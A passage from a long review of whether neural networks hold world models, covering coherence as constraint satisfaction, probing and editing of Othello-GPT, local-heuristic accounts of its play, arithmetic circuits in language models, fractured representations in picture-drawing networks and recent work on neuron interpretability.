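The last two do not always occur together, as Valentine's gyroscope example illustrates. Newton's laws imply that a spinning gyroscope hung by one end swings round instead of falling. Most people can still imagine it falling while the laws stay the same. Valentine concludes that their model lacks Gears, but they may know the laws and have failed only to propagate them.

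Valentine places models on a spectrum by how tightly connected they are, from unconnected facts to something like a system of axioms. This is distinguished from accuracy, since a model can be tightly connected and still be wrong.

### Measuring coherence

Strict entailment is too demanding when constraints are soft. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, propose a measure for such cases. They start from a set of elements, such as beliefs, and pairwise constraints with weights. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, for example because one explains the other. A negative constraint links two that resist each other. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R so as to maximise

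W = Σ w(i, j) over positive constraints with i and j in the same set + Σ w(i, j) over negative constraints with i and j in different sets

Thagard and Verbeurgt abstracted this from the goodness of fit that Rumelhart and colleagues used, so that coherence no longer depends on a network. In the room network, two inactive units added nothing to G, but here rejecting both elements satisfies a positive constraint just as well as accepting both.

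In a small case with the same structure as one of theirs, a lamp is dark and a radio is silent. A power cut would explain both, and a blown bulb would explain only the lamp. Each of these three explanatory links has a positive weight of 1, and the rivalry between the two hypotheses is a negative constraint of weight 2. The weights add up to 5, but no division scores more than 4.

| Accepted | Rejected | W | W plus 1 for each accepted observation |
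|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, radio silent, lamp dark | Blown bulb | 4 | 6 |
| Power cut, radio silent | Blown bulb, lamp dark | 4 | 5 |
| Blown bulb, lamp dark | Power cut, radio silent | 4 | 5 |
| Blown bulb | Power cut, radio silent, lamp dark | 4 | 4 |
| Blown bulb, radio silent, lamp dark | Power cut | 3 | 5 |
| All four | None | 3 | 5 |

When scored on W alone, the sensible conclusion in the first row ties with three others. One of them is its exact opposite, that the bulb has blown and the lamp is not dark. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Chapter 6 - Coherence* of an online textbook, point out that a set of beliefs always ties with its exact opposite in this way. If you reversed every belief you have, so that you believed the Moon is made of cheese and Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, your beliefs would be just as coherent as before.

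The most coherent division is also hard to find. A hundred elements can be divided in about 1.27 × 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving every case would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. They describe an approximate method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible score, but Blokpoel and van Rooij warn that a division with nearly the best score can contain very different beliefs. In the table, for example, blaming the bulb for the dark lamp and leaving the silent radio unexplained scores 5 out of a possible 6. It would therefore be unreasonable to require any system, human or artificial, to draw every consequence of what it knows, which is another reason to treat having a world model as a matter of degree.

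### A coherent set can be false

The standard objection to coherence theories is that beliefs can fit together perfectly yet have nothing to do with the world. Thagard and Verbeurgt take it seriously because they reject the idea that truth is just coherence. They think a belief is true if it corresponds to a world that exists independently of our minds. The existence of such a world is, in their view, the best explanation of why scientists can repeat one another's experiments and why people can't have whatever experiences they want.

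They respond by giving observations some credit of their own. In the last column of the table, each accepted observation adds 1, which makes the power cut the single best answer. They call this a discriminating coherence problem. An observation has an advantage but can still be rejected if too much else counts against it. In an example from Blokpoel and van Rooij, you see the prime minister arrive at parliament by bicycle and conclude that he cycles to work. You may change your mind if you learn that he lives in another city and that camera crews are waiting every time he arrives.

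The response helps only if most of the observations are accurate. In the grid of nine cells, suppose someone misreads the 2 in the top row as a 3. The same rule then produces

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every row and column satisfies its constraint, yet five of the six derived numbers are wrong. Tight constraints spread errors as readily as correct information. A false constraint would cause similar errors.

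To meet the objection, the account must add that a system models a particular domain only if its constraints are at least approximately true of that domain, as well as fitting together. Experimenters can check this more easily than philosophers can, because they can build the domain themselves. They then know the facts they have withheld from a network, and can compare its answers with those facts as well as with one another.

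### Does this amount to understanding?

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system might meet all these conditions and still not understand its domain. They define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and test the idea on three cases from philosophy.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, you put 641 dominoes in a row at the input and knock over the first. Dominoes then fall along one track if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't. Someone who follows every domino can explain why a certain domino on the divisor track never falls by saying that none of its neighbours fell, and can trace this back as far as anyone likes. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, and Gupta and Pruthi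 argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal it.

For mathematics, they cite Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want not only to check every step of a proof but also to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares (13 = 4 + 9, for example) is notorious because many mathematicians can verify it easily but still struggle to understand it. This is directly relevant to the constraint account because following a proof means drawing consequences.

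The last case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Karl Popper held that people have not understood the theory as a solution to a problem if they can picture the orbits but don't know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light at sharply separate frequencies.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a world model could include primality, or the problem Bohr faced, among its states. They argue that if states can be arbitrarily abstract, a defender can answer every failure by adding another state, which makes the claim that world models explain understanding impossible to refute.

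Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) partly answers this argument, though it was not written in response to it. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a network connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, has a pattern of internal activity that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. At the state-of-the-world level, a network connects such concepts into facts, and may update those facts as things change. At the level of principle, it has a procedure that generates a whole class of facts, so it no longer needs to store each one separately.

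Their main example of a principle comes from an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. The number a becomes a rotation of a/113 of a full turn, and adding b means rotating further. Rotations of 55 and 71 steps make 126, which is once round the circle and 13 more. The network combines the angles using formulas such as

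cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and gives each possible answer a score according to how close it lies to the resulting position. One circle is too imprecise for this, since the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 against its 1. The network uses five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

This example weakens Gupta and Pruthi's charge that abstract states make the theory irrefutable. Nanda and colleagues wanted more evidence than good answers before they credited the network with a principle. They disabled the parts of the network that seemed to carry out the rotation and measured the accuracy, then kept those parts and disabled the rest. The results could have contradicted their explanation. Researchers can similarly test whether a system that predicts the domino computer has anything like the concept of a prime.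 If it does, it should predict, without following any chain of dominoes, that the domino also stays up for 643 and 647.

The domino case shows that tracking states is different from having a principle, which Beckmann and Queloz accept. The constraint account has room for both, because a constraint can be either a principle or a fact about neighbouring dominoes. Valentine's question about what else would change partly resolves the Bohr case. If electrons could take any orbit, atoms could emit light at any frequency. Someone who can infer this understands how the orbits bear on the problem, even without knowing the history.

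Poincaré's point is harder to answer. Cn(D, C) is the same for any two sets of constraints that rule out the same worlds. A person with a list of the 12 permitted grids can derive the same facts as a person with the rule about rows and columns, but only the rule explains why those 12 are permitted. The difference shows on a four-by-four grid, where only the rule still applies. But no set of consequences, however large, identifies the important step in a proof or gives the reason for taking it. The account would need a further condition to cover this, perhaps about how a system organises its constraints.

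Beckmann and Queloz doubt that simplicity is the right criterion. Language models often answer a question by combining several partial methods. In ordinary addition, for example, one mechanism estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Philosophers have long held that the deepest understanding uses few principles. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people need to rely on few principles because their working memory is small, whereas a network with room for thousands of overlapping rules may not need to.

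## A second view: a world model represents the state of the domain

On the constraint account, whether a system has a world model depends on the conclusions it can reach. On the representation view, a network has a world model only if it encodes the state of the domain and uses that encoding to produce its output. Researchers have to look inside the network to check this, because two systems that give the same answers may work quite differently.

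Beckmann and Queloz show the appeal of the view with a thought experiment about the board game Othello. Suppose an eavesdropper at your game starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You might think the eavesdropper had memorized common sequences. Then you find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position in your game. You would naturally conclude that the eavesdropper keeps track of the board and bases the calls on it. If you then moved a seed and the next call suited the altered position, you would find it hard to believe anything else. Researchers have since done the equivalent of finding the grid and moving a seed with neural networks.

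### The definition and its conditions

Li and colleagues turned the idea into precise definitions. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, and an observation function α (the camera) turns it into the network's input X. The network computes a function f from X to its output Y, the commands to the motors. To look inside, they cut the computation in two at some layer, so that f₁ leads from the input to the internal activity Z and f₂ leads from there to the output:

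W → X → Z → Y, by way of α, f₁ and f₂

A world model M is a simplified image of W, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The function φ₁ maps the real room to a position on the plan, and the probe g reads a position from the network's activity Z. Z contains the world model if the two positions agree. Three more conditions exclude encodings that meet this condition for uninteresting reasons.

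| Condition | In symbols | Example it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image | φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, with φ₁ and g both simple | An arbitrary function of the activity, with its output named "the model" |
| Learned | No simple h from X to M with h = g ∘ f₁ | Facts that a weighted sum of the input already reveals |
| Emergent | No simple k from Y to M with k ∘ f₂ = g | A record of sentiment in a network trained to label sentiment |
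| Causal | a ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some varying feature a of the output | A floor plan in a part of Z that f₂ never uses |

If g and φ₁ did not have to be simple, anyone could pick a function g, call its output M, and define φ₁ to match. For g, "simple" usually means linear, so the probe only takes weighted sums of the activity. For φ₁, it may mean only that a person can describe the function, since nobody can write down a formula for a domain such as a living room.

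The "learned" condition excludes structure that is already in the network's input, and inputs often contain more structure than one might expect. For example, counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. If a network's input consisted of such counts, we would learn nothing about the network by finding the same map inside it. Similarly, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, but the difference between two successive angles roughly gives the speed, so it is unremarkable for a network that sees only angles to encode the speed. Floris Takens proved more generally that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a system whose state has n dimensions.

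The causal condition is needed because a large network has so much activity that some weighted sum of it will probably track some simple fact about the world by chance. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative ones. The neuron is therefore a causal world model of the reviewer's mood. A "causally complete" model would require M to determine the whole output, and this neuron doesn't qualify because mood doesn't determine the next letter.

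Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a general chatbot. They expect local ones, which hold only in some situations. They also accept approximate matches, so a network can meet the definition even if heuristics produce part of its behaviour.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had earlier worked on the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In it, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, which they called Othello-GPT, on Othello moves.

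In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. A list of moves therefore records where the players placed each disc but not its current colour.

The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, since the four centre squares start full. The data included no board or rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the team trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

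The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of units, which can compute more than weighted sums, misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The model therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

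The researchers tested whether the model used this encoding by editing it. They took a partial game, chose a square, and adjusted the model's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this in each layer from the middle of the network onwards, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missing and wrongly included moves, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the model could not have learned which moves are legal on those boards from games that reached them.

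However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, notes that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board when the model didn't. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by using linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when linear probes classified discs as black or white on the same network.

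A linear probe may be able to read whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" but not whether it is black or white. Suppose the activity contains a number t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and a number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc is black when t and m have the same sign. A linear probe for colour computes a + bt + cm and answers "black" if the result is positive. The two cases with a black disc give a + b + c and a − b − c, which add up to 2a, so a must be positive. The two cases with a white disc give a + b − c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2a, so a must be negative. Since a can't be both, no linear probe for colour gets all four cases right, even though a linear probe can read m. About 53% of the squares in the original data were empty, so a probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colours would get about 76% right, which is close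 to what the linear black-and-white probes scored.

The linear code also made the board simple to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activity in every layer, and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which in effect removes a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

### Confirmations and revisions

Researchers have since found linear board codes in many other networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), they appear even in a model with a single layer and a single attention head, and get stronger as models get deeper. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared them without using probes. They looked for a linear map from one model's activity to another's, and in some cases it matched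 up to 99% of items without any paired training examples. They consider this stronger evidence than the probes gave. It shows that the structure isn't peculiar to one network, but models trained on the same games could also share structure that doesn't represent the board, so the probes and edits are still needed.

The main revision concerns the form of the code. Linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three conditions of each of the 64 squares, and they treat "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions share parts. They used a method that Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each square s has a vector rₛ, each of the three conditions has a vector of its own, and the whole board is a sum over squares:

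B = Σ rₛvₛᵀ

where vₛ is the vector for whatever is on square s. Each term is a grid of numbers, with every entry of rₛ multiplied by every entry of vₛ. To find out whether square s is "mine", the probe computes rₛᵀBm, where m is the vector for "mine". If all the vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, this would be exactly 1 when the square is "mine" and 0 otherwise.

A probe of this form reads 99% of squares correctly with about 57,000 adjustable numbers, while the linear probes need about 98,000. Edits made with it leave almost no errors, even when they change several squares at once. It also provides a way to attach one description to several things, which the 1986 room network lacked. The vector for "mine" is the same on every square, and the square vectors form a surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible.

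### What a probe can show

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy that simple features of the input would give. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each probe with this floor. For Othello, the floor comes from a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all colour changes. It gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe gets only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the model computes the changes. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe covers 92% of the distance from its floor to a perfect score.

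Garg applied the same check to claims about large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that a linear probe could read the coordinates of places from the activity of Llama-2. Because place names differ by region, the spelling of a name alone explains 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world. The probes recover 63% to 77% of the rest. Within New York City, the probes do only about as well as spelling, so they provide no evidence of a city map.

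Probes for whether a statement is true also pass the check when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish. They reach 97%, while a classifier that sees only the wording is at chance. Probes for a user's age or gender do not pass, because the wording of the test conversations makes these obvious. Even the evidence for the world map has a weakness. Li and colleagues suspect that facts about which words occur together already contain rough geography, which a floor based on spelling does not measure.

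A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white pieces would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no simple code for the board. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network when they choose what to look for.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and read the board from the last layer of each. They calculated the direction in which a small change to the layer's activity would most improve the board reading, and the direction that would most improve the predicted move. In every model the two directions were almost at right angles, so a small change along either one would barely affect what the other improves.

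They also had a program play legal moves chosen to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. The models responded with illegal moves, but for the models trained on the largest datasets, at least 80% of these moves were also illegal on the board the probe reported. These models therefore encoded the correct information but made moves that contradicted it. Training a model to encode the board as well as predict moves hardly helped.

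These results are the main evidence against assuming that a state that can be read from a network also affects its output. They don't overturn the Othello findings, where researchers changed the network's moves by editing the state. The last layer is also a poor place to test for this effect, because earlier layers may already have used the board to choose the move.

### States and the rules that link them

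*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by a starting board and two rules. V gives the legal moves on any board, and U gives the board that results from a move. A probe tests for a representation of the board. The constraint account is about V and U, because they are the game's constraints.

The definition from 2025 requires neither rule. Li and colleagues deliberately left the effects of actions for later work, and their causal condition requires only that the output depend on M through some function φ₂. A network that encodes every Othello board perfectly but ignores diagonal lines when it picks moves would have a learned, emergent and causal world model under this definition, even though its V is wrong. A system could also meet the conditions by storing the right board for every possible sequence of moves in a table and using a second program to read the legal moves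 from that board, although nothing in the system would relate one board to the next.

Othello-GPT does better than either. It gave the right moves on boards that no game can reach, so something in it applies V quite generally. There is also some trace of U. Nanda and colleagues found that the activity encodes which discs have just changed colour, and that editing this encoding reduces errors from 1.69 to 0.49. But the model doesn't update the previous board as a player would. It has only eight layers and cannot apply up to 60 moves one after another, so it works out each board afresh from the whole list of moves. It therefore calculates the boards after moves 20 and 21 separately, and the second may not follow from the first where the two calculations were never trained to agree.

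Chawla and colleagues show that a network can represent the state largely separately from the rules, so reading the board isn't enough to find out which rules the network will follow. They trained one model on a mix of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour. A probe trained on either game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. A small pathway in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the model applied. On openings possible in both games, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one game. Pushing the pathway one way or the other changed this share to 0.68 or 0.01.

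Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also argue that decoding states reveals little about how a model captures the structure of its domain. They trained linear probes on Othello-GPT that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. But legality is also a property of a single moment, and they leave the cause of illegal moves to future work. They also found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% late in the game, which counting only illegal top predictions would miss. Other researchers have tested whether Othello models treat a board the same way when different move sequences lead to it, and some interpret Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules.

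A network can also follow the rules when the full state can't be read from it. From about the middle of the game onwards, Othello-GPT often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and sometimes it never gets the full board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. They found the same pattern when they checked only the squares that make each move legal, so the explanation can't be that the model needs only part of the board. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

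The representation view is harder to apply when the known facts don't determine a state. In the puzzle of the four seats, a solver without the third clue can be certain about Ana's seat but has no single full seating to encode. A defender can reply that a network may encode all the possibilities. Cao and colleagues mention networks that were trained on simple random processes and whose activity encodes the probability of each hidden state. This reply brings the two views closer together, because the remaining possibilities are exactly those the constraints allow. But encoding them all gets harder as the domain grows. With ten people in ten seats, a clue that fixes one person's place leaves 362,880 seatings. A network could hardly encode them one by one, but the clue and the rule of one person to a seat describe them all.

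## The sceptical view: many local rules and no model

A sceptic can accept that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to choose moves, but still question how the network gets from a list of moves to a board, and from the board to the legal moves. A human player does both with a few rules that apply everywhere. On the sceptical view, a network that uses thousands of separate rules, each for particular squares, has no model of the game, however good its answers are.

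### Othello one line at a time

In 2024, jylin04, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined Othello-GPT's units, called neurons, one by one. They reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network seems to work out the state of the board from many independent rules.

The simplest task is telling which squares are empty. Each square has a neuron in the first layer that responds when someone has just played there. The network relies on attention for earlier moves. A layer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights. One head brings in the square played one move ago, and another the square played two moves ago.

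Colours are harder to work out. One neuron in the second layer follows the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "yours". This is a reasonable guess, because every move has to trap something, and the trapped discs may well be on B4 and C4, with another of the opponent's discs on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours. If the move trapped discs along some other line, B4 and C4 may still be "mine", and the neuron pushes the network towards the wrong colour until later layers correct the mistake. The rule also doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. The researchers found that the probes' readings for single squares rose and fell repeatedly through the early layers, as one would expect if the network adds up many rules that are only usually right.

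Choosing a move takes another large set of rules. On an eight-by-eight board, the single rule that a move must trap a line of opposing discs has 1,036 cases: 336 along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. The researchers found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each respond almost exactly when one of a small group of these cases makes a particular move legal. At the strictest standard, such neurons in three layers covered about 75% of the cases. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron determines whether the network treats a move as legal. Other neurons respond to how far the game has gone, whatever the moves were, which helps because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

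The researchers called this an interim report and the conclusion their best guess, because they couldn't rule out that the network has one compact method alongside the local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later study that began as a bachelor's thesis, tested rules closer to the real game. Each rule applies when a given number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "yours" disc, so unlike the A4 rule, it depends on colour.

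Readers of the 2024 report pointed out that the design of such a network may leave little alternative to many local rules. The network has to compute each board from scratch, because the previous board is complete only in the later layers, whose output the early layers can't use. It also has to check every square at once, so even a fully general rule would need a copy for each place on the board. One reader thought that a collection of heuristics might be close to the best such a network could do. This weakens the inference from "many rules" to "no model", because some of the repetition comes from the architecture and would be there even if the network had captured the game perfectly.

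### A subtraction traced through its rules

Children learn a general method for arithmetic at school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a method in four language models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. The models had to complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =" with no written working. To locate the parts involved, the researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity from a different sum and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these sums.

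In the first layer, neurons add features to each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the answer must appear. From the middle of the network onwards, neurons respond to certain inputs, and many directly raise the scores of certain answers. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to particular digits, to remainders, or to two identical numbers.

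The simplified example below shows how such rules can together produce 158. Its range rule is the one in layer 24. The other two rules are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the choice of rules and the equal scores are invented.

| Rule | 128 | 152 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
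| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three rules computes the answer, but 158 is the only number that fits them all. Without the range rule, 128, 188 and every other number that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would fit equally well. The real model has more rules, and the others can still help when one is missing. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

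Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted one of the types. The sums the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. The neurons just boosted the right answer slightly less. In saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the accuracy from the earliest copy examined. Nanda's clock-arithmetic network changed suddenly from memorised sums to a general method, but Pythia showed no similar change.

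Both studies are now dated. The arithmetic models date from 2024 or earlier, and they represent every number up to several hundred as one token. Long subtraction works on separate digits, so Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes digits one by one might use a different method.

Later work has found similar rules in newer models, but also more structure. Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing circuits (the groups of parts that carry out a task) and used it to show that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 partly through a rough estimate, that something around 40 plus something around 50 is around 92. Another path supplies the last digit, 5, and the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model answers questions that take two steps, from a city to its state and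 from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons for the individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. Rules that feed one another like this can answer questions that no single rule covers, so "a bag" is a rather misleading name for them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A sceptic can also argue that ordinary training tends to produce disordered internal representations even when the network's outputs are perfect. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

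Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. A network takes the position of a point as input and outputs the colour at that point, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures, and a program then varied the networks that had drawn the chosen ones. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it in the usual way to produce the same colour at every point, so the two skulls look identical.

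The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the last layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, and the image remains recognisably a skull throughout. In the trained network, changing a weight produces meaningless distortions and nearly always breaks the image's symmetry.

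A simpler drawing shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to draw eyes three units to the left and right of centre. It could draw an eye wherever x² = 9, or it could have one rule for x = −3 and another for x = 3. The pictures would be the same. But changing the 9 to 16 moves both eyes to four units from centre, while changing −3 to −4 moves only one. The drawing stays symmetric in the first case because symmetry is a constraint in the network that uses x², whereas in the other network it is only a coincidence between two numbers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem: two representations can match on everything observed and still differ when someone intervenes.

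The evidence from language models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but each time it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures suggest separate mechanisms for what ought to be one skill, but they come from a handful of prompts to models that newer ones have replaced. Kumar and colleagues reply that a fixed error doesn't prove that the mechanisms have merged, since the network trained to draw the skull also produces a flawless image despite its flawed internal structure. That is true, but it also means that better answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the mechanisms or finding questions that would expose them.

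The skull networks are weak evidence about language models. The trained network had one picture to reproduce and was trained on the colour of every point, so it never had to use one side of the skull to predict the other. A language model constantly has to predict text it hasn't seen, which gives a shared mechanism some advantage. Kumar and colleagues allow that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to others. The bred and trained networks also differ in several ways at once. The bred network grew from a small one, people chose its ancestors by eye, and symmetry entered the lineage long before the skull did. An earlier study used the same breeding program without human choice, aiming directly at finished pictures, and got more bloated networks, so the fixed target may matter more than the training algorithm. Finally, changing a weight shows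 how easily a network could learn something new, not whether its present answers are consistent with each other.

### Neurons with one job

Late in 2026, several studies found that large language models are much tidier inside than the skull experiment would suggest. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one thing. Many neurons that appear to mix topics started with a single topic and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

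*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

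*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a related Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applies the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold.

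These findings are evidence against widespread entanglement, at least at the level of single neurons. They are much weaker evidence against fracture, since a model could have one neuron that only counts bricks and another that only counts apples. They also don't show that the parts fit together. The A4 neuron in Othello-GPT and the neuron for results between 150 and 180 each have a single function, yet sceptics cite both as evidence that there is no model. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons concern related concepts, so a person can read how the fact is stored, but changing only a few of them may leave the rest supporting the old fact.

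### Mitchell, Marcus and a reply

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Melanie Mitchell uses the Othello rules to argue that a network can encode the state of a domain and still lack a good model of it. By her definition, a world model must capture something causal and abstract about the world, and be relevant and easy to use. Nanda's edits persuaded her that Othello-GPT's board is causal, but she compares the rules behind it to Ptolemy's epicycles, circles that predicted the planets' positions quite accurately without explaining them. Such a collection of rules stops working when conditions change. Her example is Othello on a ten-by-ten board, where the rule for legal moves has 2,256 cases instead of 1,036, and a list of the old cases doesn't supply the new ones.

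The example is a little unfair as a test of Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares and so couldn't play on such a board whatever it had learned. A fairer test would change the task but keep the same board. Mitchell also guesses that people form abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, and suggests that machines may need similar limits. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that networks need such compact principles.

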